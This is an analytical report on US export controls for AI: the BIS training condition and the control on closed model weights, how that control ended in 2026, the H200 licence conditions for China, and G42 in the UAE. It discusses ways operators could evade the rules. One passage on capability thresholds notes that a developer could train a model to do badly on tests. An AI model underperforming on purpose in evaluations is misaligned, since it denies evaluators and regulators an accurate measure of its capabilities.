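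Paragraph 7 does not specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning count together toward the 25 percent limit. If they do, all rounds combined can use at most 25 percent of the original training's operations. If each round gets a fresh allowance based on the original training, four rounds can add as many operations as that training used. If each fine-tuned model becomes the "original" for the next round, the total can grow by a factor of 1.25 each time, so four rounds can add 144 percent. The word "original" suggests a fixed baseline, which makes the last reading the weakest, but the paragraph gives no basis for choosing between the other two.

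Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Producing an attempt takes the same kind of computation as answering a user. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length for each one it trains on, the attempts take 20N operations per piece of text trained on and the training takes 6N, so 77 percent of the computation looks like inference. The notes count the operations for "all steps" of training, which seems to include the attempts. But they exclude the collection of training data, and a developer could argue that generating attempts is data collection. The developer could run the attempts in Malaysia and adjust the weights in Texas, and the Malaysian operator would see only work that resembled permitted inference.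 The paragraph also does not specify whether reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning and so falls under the 25 percent allowance.

BIS anticipated distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. If there were several such models, the developer added only the largest training run. Suppose a company spends 10^24 operations training a small model mainly on the unpublished outputs of a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model would take about three days to train on 10,000 H100s, but it would count as a frontier model under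 paragraph 7.

A developer could avoid this result by keeping the share of such data at ten percent or less, by publishing the outputs before training on them, or by choosing a source model with published weights. An honest developer might also be unable to calculate the total, because the owner of a closed model need not disclose how many operations were used to train it.

The ten percent rule has the same abrupt effect on synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. A run of 6 × 10^25 operations might use data that an open-weight model took another 5 × 10^25 operations to generate. If the synthetic data accounts for 30 percent of the training operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the run is forbidden abroad, but if it accounts for 9 percent, the total is 6 × 10^25 and the run is allowed. To check the total, an auditor would have to trace where the data came from, and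 another company in another country may have produced it months earlier.

ECCN 4E091 did not cover models with published weights, but a new model is unpublished until its release, even if its developer intends to publish the weights. The guidelines stated that nothing in them prevented intentional publication, and did not address the training that comes first. A developer could have trained a large model in breach of the condition and then published its weights. ECCN 4E091 would no longer have covered the model, but BIS could still have punished the operator for the earlier training.

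### Reports, audits and loss of status

The guidelines required each validated end user to send BIS a chip count for every facility on 1 February and 1 August. The count listed the chips the company had bought, moved and installed, and accounted for any it had lost, damaged or resold. Another part of the rule required reports on 15 January and 15 July listing the current inventory and when the chips had arrived. National validated end users had to attach a list of current customers. Each validated end user also had to keep records for five years, show them to BIS on request, cooperate with audits of its records and facilities, and report any requirement it had failed to meet.

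If an operator broke the terms, the Bureau of Industry and Security could revoke its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it further chips or licenses, and seek other penalties under US law. As with a revoked license, the main threat was the loss of future chips, since chips already installed would have kept running.

None of these terms measured training. A chip count sets an upper limit on the computation an operator could have done, but the limit is very loose for a large fleet. 40,000 H100s running at full speed for the 181 days between the February and August reports could perform 6.2 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits, enough for six frontier runs. An operator could use the count to show that it had not completed such a run between two reports only if it had fewer than about 6,500 H100s, or fewer than half that number if it could have trained at 8 bits.

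The customer lists would have helped an auditor apply the second prohibition, because the auditor could look up each customer's headquarters and ownership. The lists would not have shown whether a customer trained a model or ran one. Paragraph 15, on cybersecurity, came closest to covering this, since it required operators to keep usage logs and monitor fine-tuning services. It did not require the logs to record the number of operations, distinguish training from inference, or show which jobs belonged to the same model. Where an importing country's data laws restricted access to such logs, BIS might not have been able to see them at all.

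BIS required companies applying for national status to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. It did not ask for a comparable way to verify what the chips were doing.

### Other ways to write the condition

BIS chose to limit the operations used for each model. That limit is precisely defined, but it needs the most evidence to verify. Someone has to record the activity of every chip, separate training from inference, and connect jobs at different sites and times to one model. BIS could have made the last task easier by instead limiting each customer's total training per quarter across all models. The auditor would then need each customer's total and a way to detect when two customers were really the same company.

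BIS could instead have prohibited models above a certain level of capability. It described the number of training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. A capability limit would cover a small model that had learned a great deal from a stronger one, and it would apply regardless of where the training data came from. Evaluators would need access to the model and an agreed set of tests to enforce the limit. An operator that rents out chips normally has no access to its customers' models, so it could not check compliance itself. Evaluators could also test a model only after some or all of its training, and a developer could submit an earlier version or train the model to do badly on the tests.

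A limit on cluster size is much easier to inspect. Inspectors count the chips and examine the network that connects them, without looking at any customer's code. But such a limit also restricts large-scale inference and still allows a slow training run on a smaller cluster. BIS adopted something close to it in November 2026, when it required a license for chips bound for data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies and others based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years for 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and work as one, so an operator can't avoid it just by dividing a customer's capacity between two connected buildings. The auditor still has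 to examine the rental contracts and the network, but not the customer's purpose.

The last alternative is a duty to declare large training runs in advance. BIS noted that developers of advanced models set a "compute budget", a fixed number of operations, before training begins, so they would have a figure to declare. An auditor would compare the declarations with the operator's usage records and ask about any large block of undeclared computation. An undeclared run would be a breach even if its exact size was in dispute. The main drawback is that developers would have to reveal the timing and scale of their next models to a government, and perhaps to a data center company that also works for their competitors. The guidelines already required advance notice of other things. Universal validated end users had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and the rule required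 180 days' notice before shipments to a new data center.

A declaration requirement combined with a limit on rented capacity would probably have been easier to enforce than paragraph 7. Violating either rule leaves a discrepancy that an auditor can find in contracts or usage records, whereas enforcing paragraph 7 required a full history of the model.

### The case for the condition, and the objections

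BIS based its case on the ease of copying weights. If someone stole an advanced model's weights even once, the government would have little chance of stopping further copies, and whoever held them could more easily remove the developers' safeguards. Because any place where a company trains a frontier model holds its weights, BIS wanted that training to happen where governments had taken measures against diversion. It also argued that a staged spread would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters were everywhere. In the meantime, foreign users could still reach the best models over the internet.

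According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Some allies had an obvious grievance, because the list of countries included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. A validated operator could train a frontier model in Germany but not in neighboring Poland, which is also a NATO ally. A government that offered Washington security assurances could have its country's general chip allocation doubled, but those assurances did not add the country to the list that paragraph 7 used. BIS said it had selected countries with measures against diversion and with an environment that would encourage companies to use AI for shared security interests. These criteria explain why there was a list, but Poland could not tell from them what it would have to do to join.

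American companies could object that BIS itself acknowledged US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead in AI, yet barred them from using clusters outside the listed countries for frontier training. But 18 foreign countries remained open for that training, and developers could fine-tune and serve their models in many others. The restriction would have hurt most if the cheapest land and electricity were outside the listed countries.

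A fixed threshold is also open to the objection that defeated the old supercomputer limits. As chips improved and ordinary models grew, operators would have had a legitimate reason to exceed 10^26 operations. BIS partly addressed this by exempting models no more capable than the best published one, which would have raised the effective limit over time without a new rule. But operators would have had to keep track of a changing standard.

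The most damaging objection to the condition is that BIS could not detect a careful violation. Defenders can reply that a signed promise still has legal force when a breach comes to light another way, such as through an employee, a dispute with a customer, or a developer's own announcement of a new model. Large cloud companies with American business would have had much to lose from such a disclosure. That risk would have done less to deter a customer that split its training among several operators under different names, since the customer had signed nothing and had no status for BIS to revoke.

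## The control on closed model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

The training condition for data center operators used the definition of a frontier model in ECCN 4E091, another part of the AI Diffusion Rule. ECCN 4E091 also required a license to send a frontier model's weights abroad, even if the developer had bought all its chips lawfully. BIS never enforced this requirement either.

### Who could receive the weights

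ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as all the values a model learns in training. The entry did not cover a model's code, architecture or training methods.

The license requirement applied to every country, including Canada and Britain. BIS would presume approval for the 18 allied countries and denial for all others. BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent on this point. One passage applies the presumption of denial to "every license application" for such weights, while a later passage, which goes through the regulation provision by provision, limits it to countries outside the allied list. The later passage is more specific and probably reflects what officials would have done.

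Most American developers would seldom have needed to apply for a license, because an exception covered their usual transfers. They could send weights to a company's sites anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if the company and its ultimate parent were both based in the United States or a listed allied country. The exporter also had to make sure that the recipient had adopted certain security measures from the validated end user guidelines.

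The recipient's home country mattered more than the location of the server. An American developer could copy its weights to its own data center in Mumbai to serve Indian users, but could not use the exception to send the weights to an Indian company's data center in London.

US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. BIS waived the license requirement for such releases to employees of companies based in the United States and the allied countries. Without the waiver, AI developers would have needed licenses for some of their own engineers.

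Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet. BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely on an American server, provided they can't download it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The AI Diffusion Rule added no restrictions on that kind of access.

### Weights made outside the United States

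BIS extended the control to foreign developers through a new foreign direct product rule. The rule treated the data center as a plant, the AI chips and servers as the plant's major components, and the weights as its product. If the chips were subject to US export regulations, so were the weights, wherever the training took place.

A frontier model that a French company trained in France on Nvidia chips would therefore have been under American jurisdiction. The company could have kept the model in France or sent it to a German company under the license exception. It would have needed a BIS license to send the model to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

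Once a foreign-made model fell under ECCN 4E091, it stayed there after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), even if the developer did that work on chips outside US control. But a model trained from the start on such chips was outside the rule. BIS considered such training unlikely in January 2025. It said that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with American technology.

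Weights could also leave the country after a transfer inside the United States. Suppose the American subsidiary of a Malaysian company rents a cluster in Virginia, trains a frontier model on it and receives the weights there. The cloud company has delivered them to a domestic customer, which may then send them to Kuala Lumpur. BIS responded with a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter should investigate before it goes ahead. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the text, which describes a company that provides computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a foreign-based entity. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the red flag was meant to help American cloud providers spot possible diversion when they deliver weights to a foreign company's US subsidiary. The cloud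 provider was responsible for asking where the weights would go, and would often have had only the customer's word to rely on.

### The exclusions for open weights

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to published weights. BIS reasoned that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also said that small research groups used open models to study safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks, that small companies had built leading translation programs on them, and that governments and independent researchers could examine them for risks. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the dangers "for now" and said it would keep watching.

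A company that wanted to sell a frontier model's weights to one Brazilian bank needed a license, which BIS would review under a presumption of denial, but it could publish the same weights to the world without one. BIS relied on commercial interest to prevent publication, because it judged that developers of the most advanced closed models guarded them closely.

A note to the entry also excluded models that a company had made by training a published model further and then kept closed. Another note excluded closed models that were no better than the best published one. Both depended on a quantity that can be called T, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model. BIS would have judged capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In symbols:

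lowest number of operations controlled = the larger of 10^26 and T

further training allowed on a published model = the larger of 2 × 10^25 and 0.25 × T

| T | Control starts at | Further training allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

As T rises, the control covers fewer closed models. BIS argued that nothing was lost, because anyone who wanted an AI model for a harmful purpose could download the best open one and so had no reason to steal a worse closed one.

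BIS described this exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compared numbers of training operations. It also didn't specify whose training methods determined the number "needed". Suppose the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and an American company with better methods used 3 × 10^26 to train a much stronger model. If the number needed is what the open model's developer used, the American model is exempt, although it is what BIS wanted to protect. If it is what the American company would have needed to match the open model, the company's stronger model is controlled. The company could classify its own model, relying on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

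### How open models would have narrowed the control

In January 2025 the exclusion for weaker closed models had no practical effect, because no known open-weight model had passed 10^26 operations. It would have begun to have an effect once somebody published an open-weight model that passed that level.

If BIS had been enforcing ECCN 4E091 when a Chinese company released weights as capable as those of a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, American officials would have had to test the released model, estimate how many operations it takes to match it, and perhaps raise the threshold for every closed model. The Chinese company's release would have narrowed the American export control, but the control would still have covered any more capable closed models.

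How much the control covered would have depended on how far closed models led open ones. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing their training operations "by several multiples each year". If the increase were fourfold a year and the best open model matched the best closed model of six months earlier, the operations used to train the largest closed model would have grown by a factor of 4^0.5, or 2, in that time. The control would then cover only models trained with more than half as many operations as the largest. With a three-month lead, it would cover only those above about 70 percent. On these figures, which leave out improvements in training methods, the control would have shrunk to the newest few models, which is close to what BIS intended.

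Using average benchmark scores is harder to defend. If the developer of the best open model had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, a closed model whose developer had left that material in could score lower on average and still be better at hacking. The exclusion would have released that closed model from control, even though a hostile government would have good reason to steal it.

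### Operations as a proxy for capability

BIS wanted to control dangerous capabilities but had no agreed way to measure them. It used the number of training operations as a proxy, citing research that a model's performance depends largely on its number of weights, the amount of training data and the number of operations used in training. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make activities that threatened national security significantly easier to carry out.

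A count of operations has practical advantages. The developer chooses the count before training starts, so it can know in advance whether its model will need a license. The developer also can't lower the count by making the model perform badly on a test.

But BIS claimed a general consensus only for "a fixed model architecture", and developers keep changing their architectures and methods. BIS wrote that open models were behind because developers of closed models had secret advances that gave them more capability from the same computing resources. Two models trained with the same number of operations could therefore differ greatly in capability.

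Researchers call the relation between operations and performance a scaling law. It predicts a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data.

The usual form of such a law is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of training operations, and the other letters are constants for a given method. E is the loss that no amount of training removes. Each doubling of C cuts the rest of the loss by the same fraction, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

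Suppose a developer had been increasing its operations fourfold every year, and its loss then began to fall three times as fast. To achieve that with operations alone, it would have to increase them at least 64-fold (4^3) a year. Few companies could add chips that fast, so most of the acceleration would probably have come from better methods or data, which change the constants.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model with lower loss may not be better at designing a weapon. Still, better methods are a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If they cut the training operations needed for a given capability to a tenth, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25, well below the threshold. Training it would take about 29 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

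The threshold in ECCN 4E091 rose when open models improved, but it could not fall below 10^26 operations unless BIS wrote a new rule. A lower threshold would also have covered older, less efficient models that posed little danger.

Progress in training methods also weakens the case for protecting only the weights, which was based on the view that rivals could easily reconstruct everything else. A rival that steals a method ten times as efficient can train its own model with a tenth of the chips and reuse the method for the next model.

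### Controlling weights or controlling training

A restriction on training applies before the model exists, while a restriction on weights applies whenever someone wants to move the file. If an inspector discovers a forbidden training run in its second month, the operator can stop it before there is a finished model to recover, but a single failure defeats a restriction on weights. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and then has permanent access to all the model's capabilities.

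They also leave very different evidence. A training run of 10^26 operations occupies 10,000 H100s for most of a year, and over that time it produces electricity bills, rental contracts and usage records. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 2 terabytes. They fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry them in about 27 minutes:

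2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits / 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds

The owner might notice the transfer in its network logs, but the original file would still be in place. BIS would probably learn of a breach only if the owner reported it, an employee talked, or a foreign company offered a suspiciously similar model.

Each control has a large gap that the other fills. If a Brazilian company had trained a frontier model in its own data center in São Paulo and run it there, the foreign direct product rule would have given the United States jurisdiction over the weights. But the company apparently would not have needed a license, because it would not have exported the weights or passed them to anyone else. Only a restriction on its chips or its training would have stopped it.

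A restriction on training is equally useless if a developer in Texas trains a model lawfully and a spy copies the weights, because the spy's employer gets the model without having to train it. Neither control stops a foreign company from querying the model over the internet and training a smaller model on its answers, unless that training is itself restricted.

The best argument for controlling weights is that theft is the quickest way to obtain a frontier model, and limits on chip exports cannot undo it. Because thieves do not apply for licenses, the control would have worked mainly by making security a condition of the license exception, so that developers had to protect weights wherever they stored them abroad. This was a small burden when they dealt with companies in allied countries. The control did not protect weights kept on servers in the United States, which needed no export license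 and which thieves could also reach over the internet.

Supporters of a training restriction can answer that governments should control the activity they have some chance of seeing. Few companies own enough chips for a frontier run, and those that do want to buy more. A training restriction also applies before a developer publishes its model, while ECCN 4E091 stopped applying once the weights were public. Although a leak is permanent, its value falls as open models catch up. If open models are six months behind, a thief gains about six months. A military or a group building a biological weapon might do a great deal in that time, but the loss is still smaller than BIS's language suggests.

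A breach of a training restriction would leave more evidence than a breach of a weights control, so by that measure training is the better thing to license. The useful part of the weights control was its security standard, which a government could impose directly on developers at home and abroad. A government that restricted only training would still need such a standard, because otherwise a foreign buyer could obey every condition on its chips and run a stolen model on them.

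### How the control ended

After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies could ignore ECCN 4E091 with little risk, but the rule had also restated some older requirements, and it was unclear whether those still applied. BIS's May 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies was meant to settle one such question, according to Crowell & Moring.

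The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the control on closed model weights when it took effect on 19 November. It rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that the rule "has never been enforced". Following an executive order, it also replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI.

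Morrison Foerster reports that BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 and several license exceptions but kept an exception for companies that make and store advanced chips, along with the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for the chips themselves. The separate product rule for weights applied only to items in ECCN 4E091, so deleting that entry left the rule with nothing to cover.

It is less certain whether BIS also removed paragraph 7, the training condition. The November rule amends Part 748, which contains the validated end user guidelines, but its summary does not mention the paragraph. The general statement of rescission does not settle the matter either, because BIS kept some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the validated end user program for data centers predates the rule.

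The condition on training no longer has any effect, even if it is still in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) guidelines bar an operator from training "an AI model specified in ECCN 4E091", and since 19 November 2026 that entry has specified no models. To revive the condition, BIS would have to write a new definition of a frontier model, and it could then choose a measure other than 10^26 operations.

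BIS did not replace the worldwide control on weights. It had already included a narrower clause on transferring weights in its January 2026 conditions for buyers of H200 chips in China. The November rule instead restricts how much computing power data centers abroad may supply to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS says it is concerned about both training and running advanced models.

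## The January 2026 conditions on H200 chips for China

BIS's January 2026 terms for selling chips to China included a clause on model weights, which was narrower than the control on weights that BIS formally ended ten months later. In December 2025 President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS had presumed that it would deny applications to send such chips to China or Macau. On 15 January 2026 it changed its rules to judge each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

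Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and it largely determines how fast the chip can generate text. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, about 15,800 TPP, but faster memory. AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900 TPP and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, is just under both limits.

The easier review covers only exports that leave from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. US law bars the government from charging for export license applications, and the tariff may be a way around that, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data center in a third country.

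### Supply and testing

An exporter that wants the easier review must make nine certifications, several of which protect American buyers. The exporter must report how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers and show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Its exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would therefore have a quota of zero. BIS can check compliance with the quota using the exporter's own sales records.

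Before each shipment, an independent laboratory picks a sample of chips from the batch and tests them. BIS requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The laboratory confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than stated in the application. This would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip under the H200's name. But the test takes place before the buyer has used the chips, so it provides no evidence of how they are used later. Many people saw the test as a way for the government to collect its 25 percent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*.

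### Customers and outputs

The exporter also confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no party to the sale is under certain US sanctions or on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies. None of these barred parties may use the chips remotely. The exporter sends BIS an account of how the buyer screens its customers and secures its site, along with a list of the buyer's expected cloud customers that are in any of eight countries, including China, Iran and Russia, or have parent companies there. A large Chinese cloud company might have to name thousands of businesses, and its list would soon be out of date.

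How well the ban on listed companies works depends on how complete the list is. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that this was the longest such gap in more than a decade.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify two promises about the models trained on the chips. The first is that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights to a user that the license does not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The wording could also mean that every transfer needs BIS's approval, even to a disclosed user. The second is that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will give barred parties direct or indirect remote access to "any algorithm trained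 on the AI commodities".

The promise about remote access goes further than ECCN 4E091, which let foreigners use closed models over the internet. A Chinese cloud company with a public chatbot trained on H200s would have to keep every blacklisted university and arms maker from using it. Both promises also cover models of any size, including small translation programs.

These conditions do not bind a buyer that uses all its computing power itself. A carmaker without a cloud business could train a driving model on H200s and give the weights to a supplier without asking BIS, as long as the supplier was not a barred party.

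BIS did not write an exception for published weights either. Several Chinese companies release models for anyone to download, so no license could list everyone who receives the weights. Read literally, the clause requires a Chinese cloud company to get BIS's approval before it publishes a model it trained on H200s. BIS may not have intended this, since it had exempted published weights from ECCN 4E091 a year earlier.

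### No limit on the size of a training run

The certifications restrict who may use the chips and who may receive the resulting models, but they set no limit on training. BIS expects the buyer to "manage and limit" its customers' training and inference, but only to keep out unauthorized users. An approved buyer can train a model with 10^26 or even 10^27 operations and keep it.

A condition BIS wrote in January 2025 would have barred approved operators in Poland or Malaysia from training frontier models on their own chips, but the 2026 terms allow an approved company in China to do so. BIS could still add a training limit to an individual license. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, said the company's approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), but he did not describe the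 conditions.

### How a breach of the weights clause could come to light

Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou buys 10,000 H200s, and one of its customers trains a model on them and sends the weights to a company that the license does not mention. None of the nine certifications requires the cloud company to keep usage logs or to report to Washington after delivery. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. Even if an American inspector got into the data center, counting the chips would not reveal the transfer, because all 10,000 would still be there.

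As with ECCN 4E091, BIS would probably need a tip or a suspiciously good model to learn of the transfer. Investigators would then have to show which chips the customer had used, because a weights file does not record the hardware it came from. A company that also owned Chinese processors, or rented chips outside China, could say it had trained the model on those. Investigators could estimate whether those other chips were sufficient, but they would probably need the suspects' own training logs to be sure. A chip that recorded its own work might provide better evidence, though China objects to tracking features in American chips.

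### Who would answer for it

The exporter makes the certifications, but the buyer has most of the information about customers and models. The exporter's legal position would depend on when the buyer decided to break the promise.

If the buyer had planned the transfer and hidden it, Nvidia's certification would have been false from the start. That would void the license from the day of issue, because the regulation makes no exception for an exporter that believed what it was told. Nvidia would then have shipped the chips without a valid license. The buyer would also have broken the law, because BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids anyone to mislead the agency "indirectly through any other person". Criminal penalties of up to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison apply only to willful violations, so a deceived exporter would mainly risk civil penalties.

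If the buyer was honest at first and changed its mind later, the certification was true when Nvidia signed it. But BIS treats certifications as continuing statements, so anyone who has made one must notify the agency in writing on learning of facts that suggest a material change. Nvidia would have to report a transfer it heard about, but the certifications don't oblige it to look for one. The case against the buyer would be clearest if BIS had written the promise into the license as a condition directed at the buyer, and Nvidia had given the buyer that condition in writing.

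The clause also covers the buyer's cloud customers, whom Nvidia may never have dealt with. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS also authorized the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn, so some sales put another company between Nvidia and the buyer. Nvidia could then have to vouch for what a customer of Lenovo's customer will do with a file.

In February 2026 the US government was willing to approve a sale to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed terms on customer screening, according to a source quoted by The Standard. Nvidia replied that screening was not the issue. It said it was an intermediary and could not accept or reject conditions on its own, because its customers would have to comply with them. It also said the conditions had to be "commercially practical".

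Such bargaining is a normal part of licensing. A former Commerce official told Reuters, in the report The Standard carried, that any changes an applicant proposes to the conditions need the reviewing agencies' agreement. BIS had estimated that its new policy would bring 100 more applications a year and add a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application.

### Licenses granted and chips delivered

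Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce official told a House hearing that the department had not approved any H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. Approvals then came quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed them up, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

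On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license records that are normally confidential. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If the 50 percent cap applied to all the approved chips, exporters could ship them all only after selling about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers.

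Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) lists the figures for four buyers as of 11 May. The last column below shows how long each buyer would need to complete a training run of 10^26 operations if all its approved chips were H200s working together at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Days for 10^26 operations |
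|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 | 39 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 20 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 68 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 731 |

The approved quantities would thus have let three of the four finish a frontier run in ten weeks or less. Quartz had reported a cap of 75,000 chips for each company. Alibaba's approval matches that figure, but Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for twice as many.

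Far fewer chips arrived. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. Beijing began issuing import licenses case by case, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

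By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 293 days on 10,000 H200s. China's import policy therefore did more than the American conditions to slow frontier training on these chips.

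Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, the price would have been only $4,000 a chip, far below that of an H200, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of those chips as sales in that quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume.

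### The dispute in Congress

The published records raised doubts about the customer checks. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, Inquisitr reports. The certifications exclude companies that meet BIS's own, separate definition of a military user and do not mention the Defense Department's list. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the approvals called into question whether Commerce had conducted any serious national security review.

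Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that the companies had empty offices and ties to sanctioned firms. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them, but every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". If an exporter can misjudge whether a buyer has a working office, its assurances about that buyer's cloud customers and their models deserve little confidence.

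Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, concluded from the records that BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, a figure that defenders of the process can cite. BIS said that several agencies took part in the decisions. The Senate Banking Committee planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November.

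The conditions themselves can also be defended, because a buyer of smuggled or Chinese-made chips promises Washington nothing, while a licensed buyer has to identify its customers and has a reason to comply if it wants more chips. That incentive was weak by late November because Beijing was restricting imports and Nvidia had stopped shipping. A Chinese company that already had its 10,000 H200s could still lose access to other American goods if it broke its promises, but it had little prospect of getting more H200s.

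## The United Arab Emirates: from license conditions to license-free chips

Chinese buyers of H200 chips still need a license and must accept its conditions. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the government and a short list of companies have needed no license for AI chips since 10 July 2026. The main Emirati company on the list is G42, an AI and data center group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The list also includes Core42, G42's cloud computing subsidiary. Both companies had earlier received American chips under conditions, and most of what outsiders know about those conditions comes from G42 and the press.

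### How G42 came to receive American chips

American officials worried mainly about G42's links to China. The company had worked with the Chinese telecom firm Huawei, and US spy agencies warned that it could pass on American technology, according to the news report *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military. It broke off business with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

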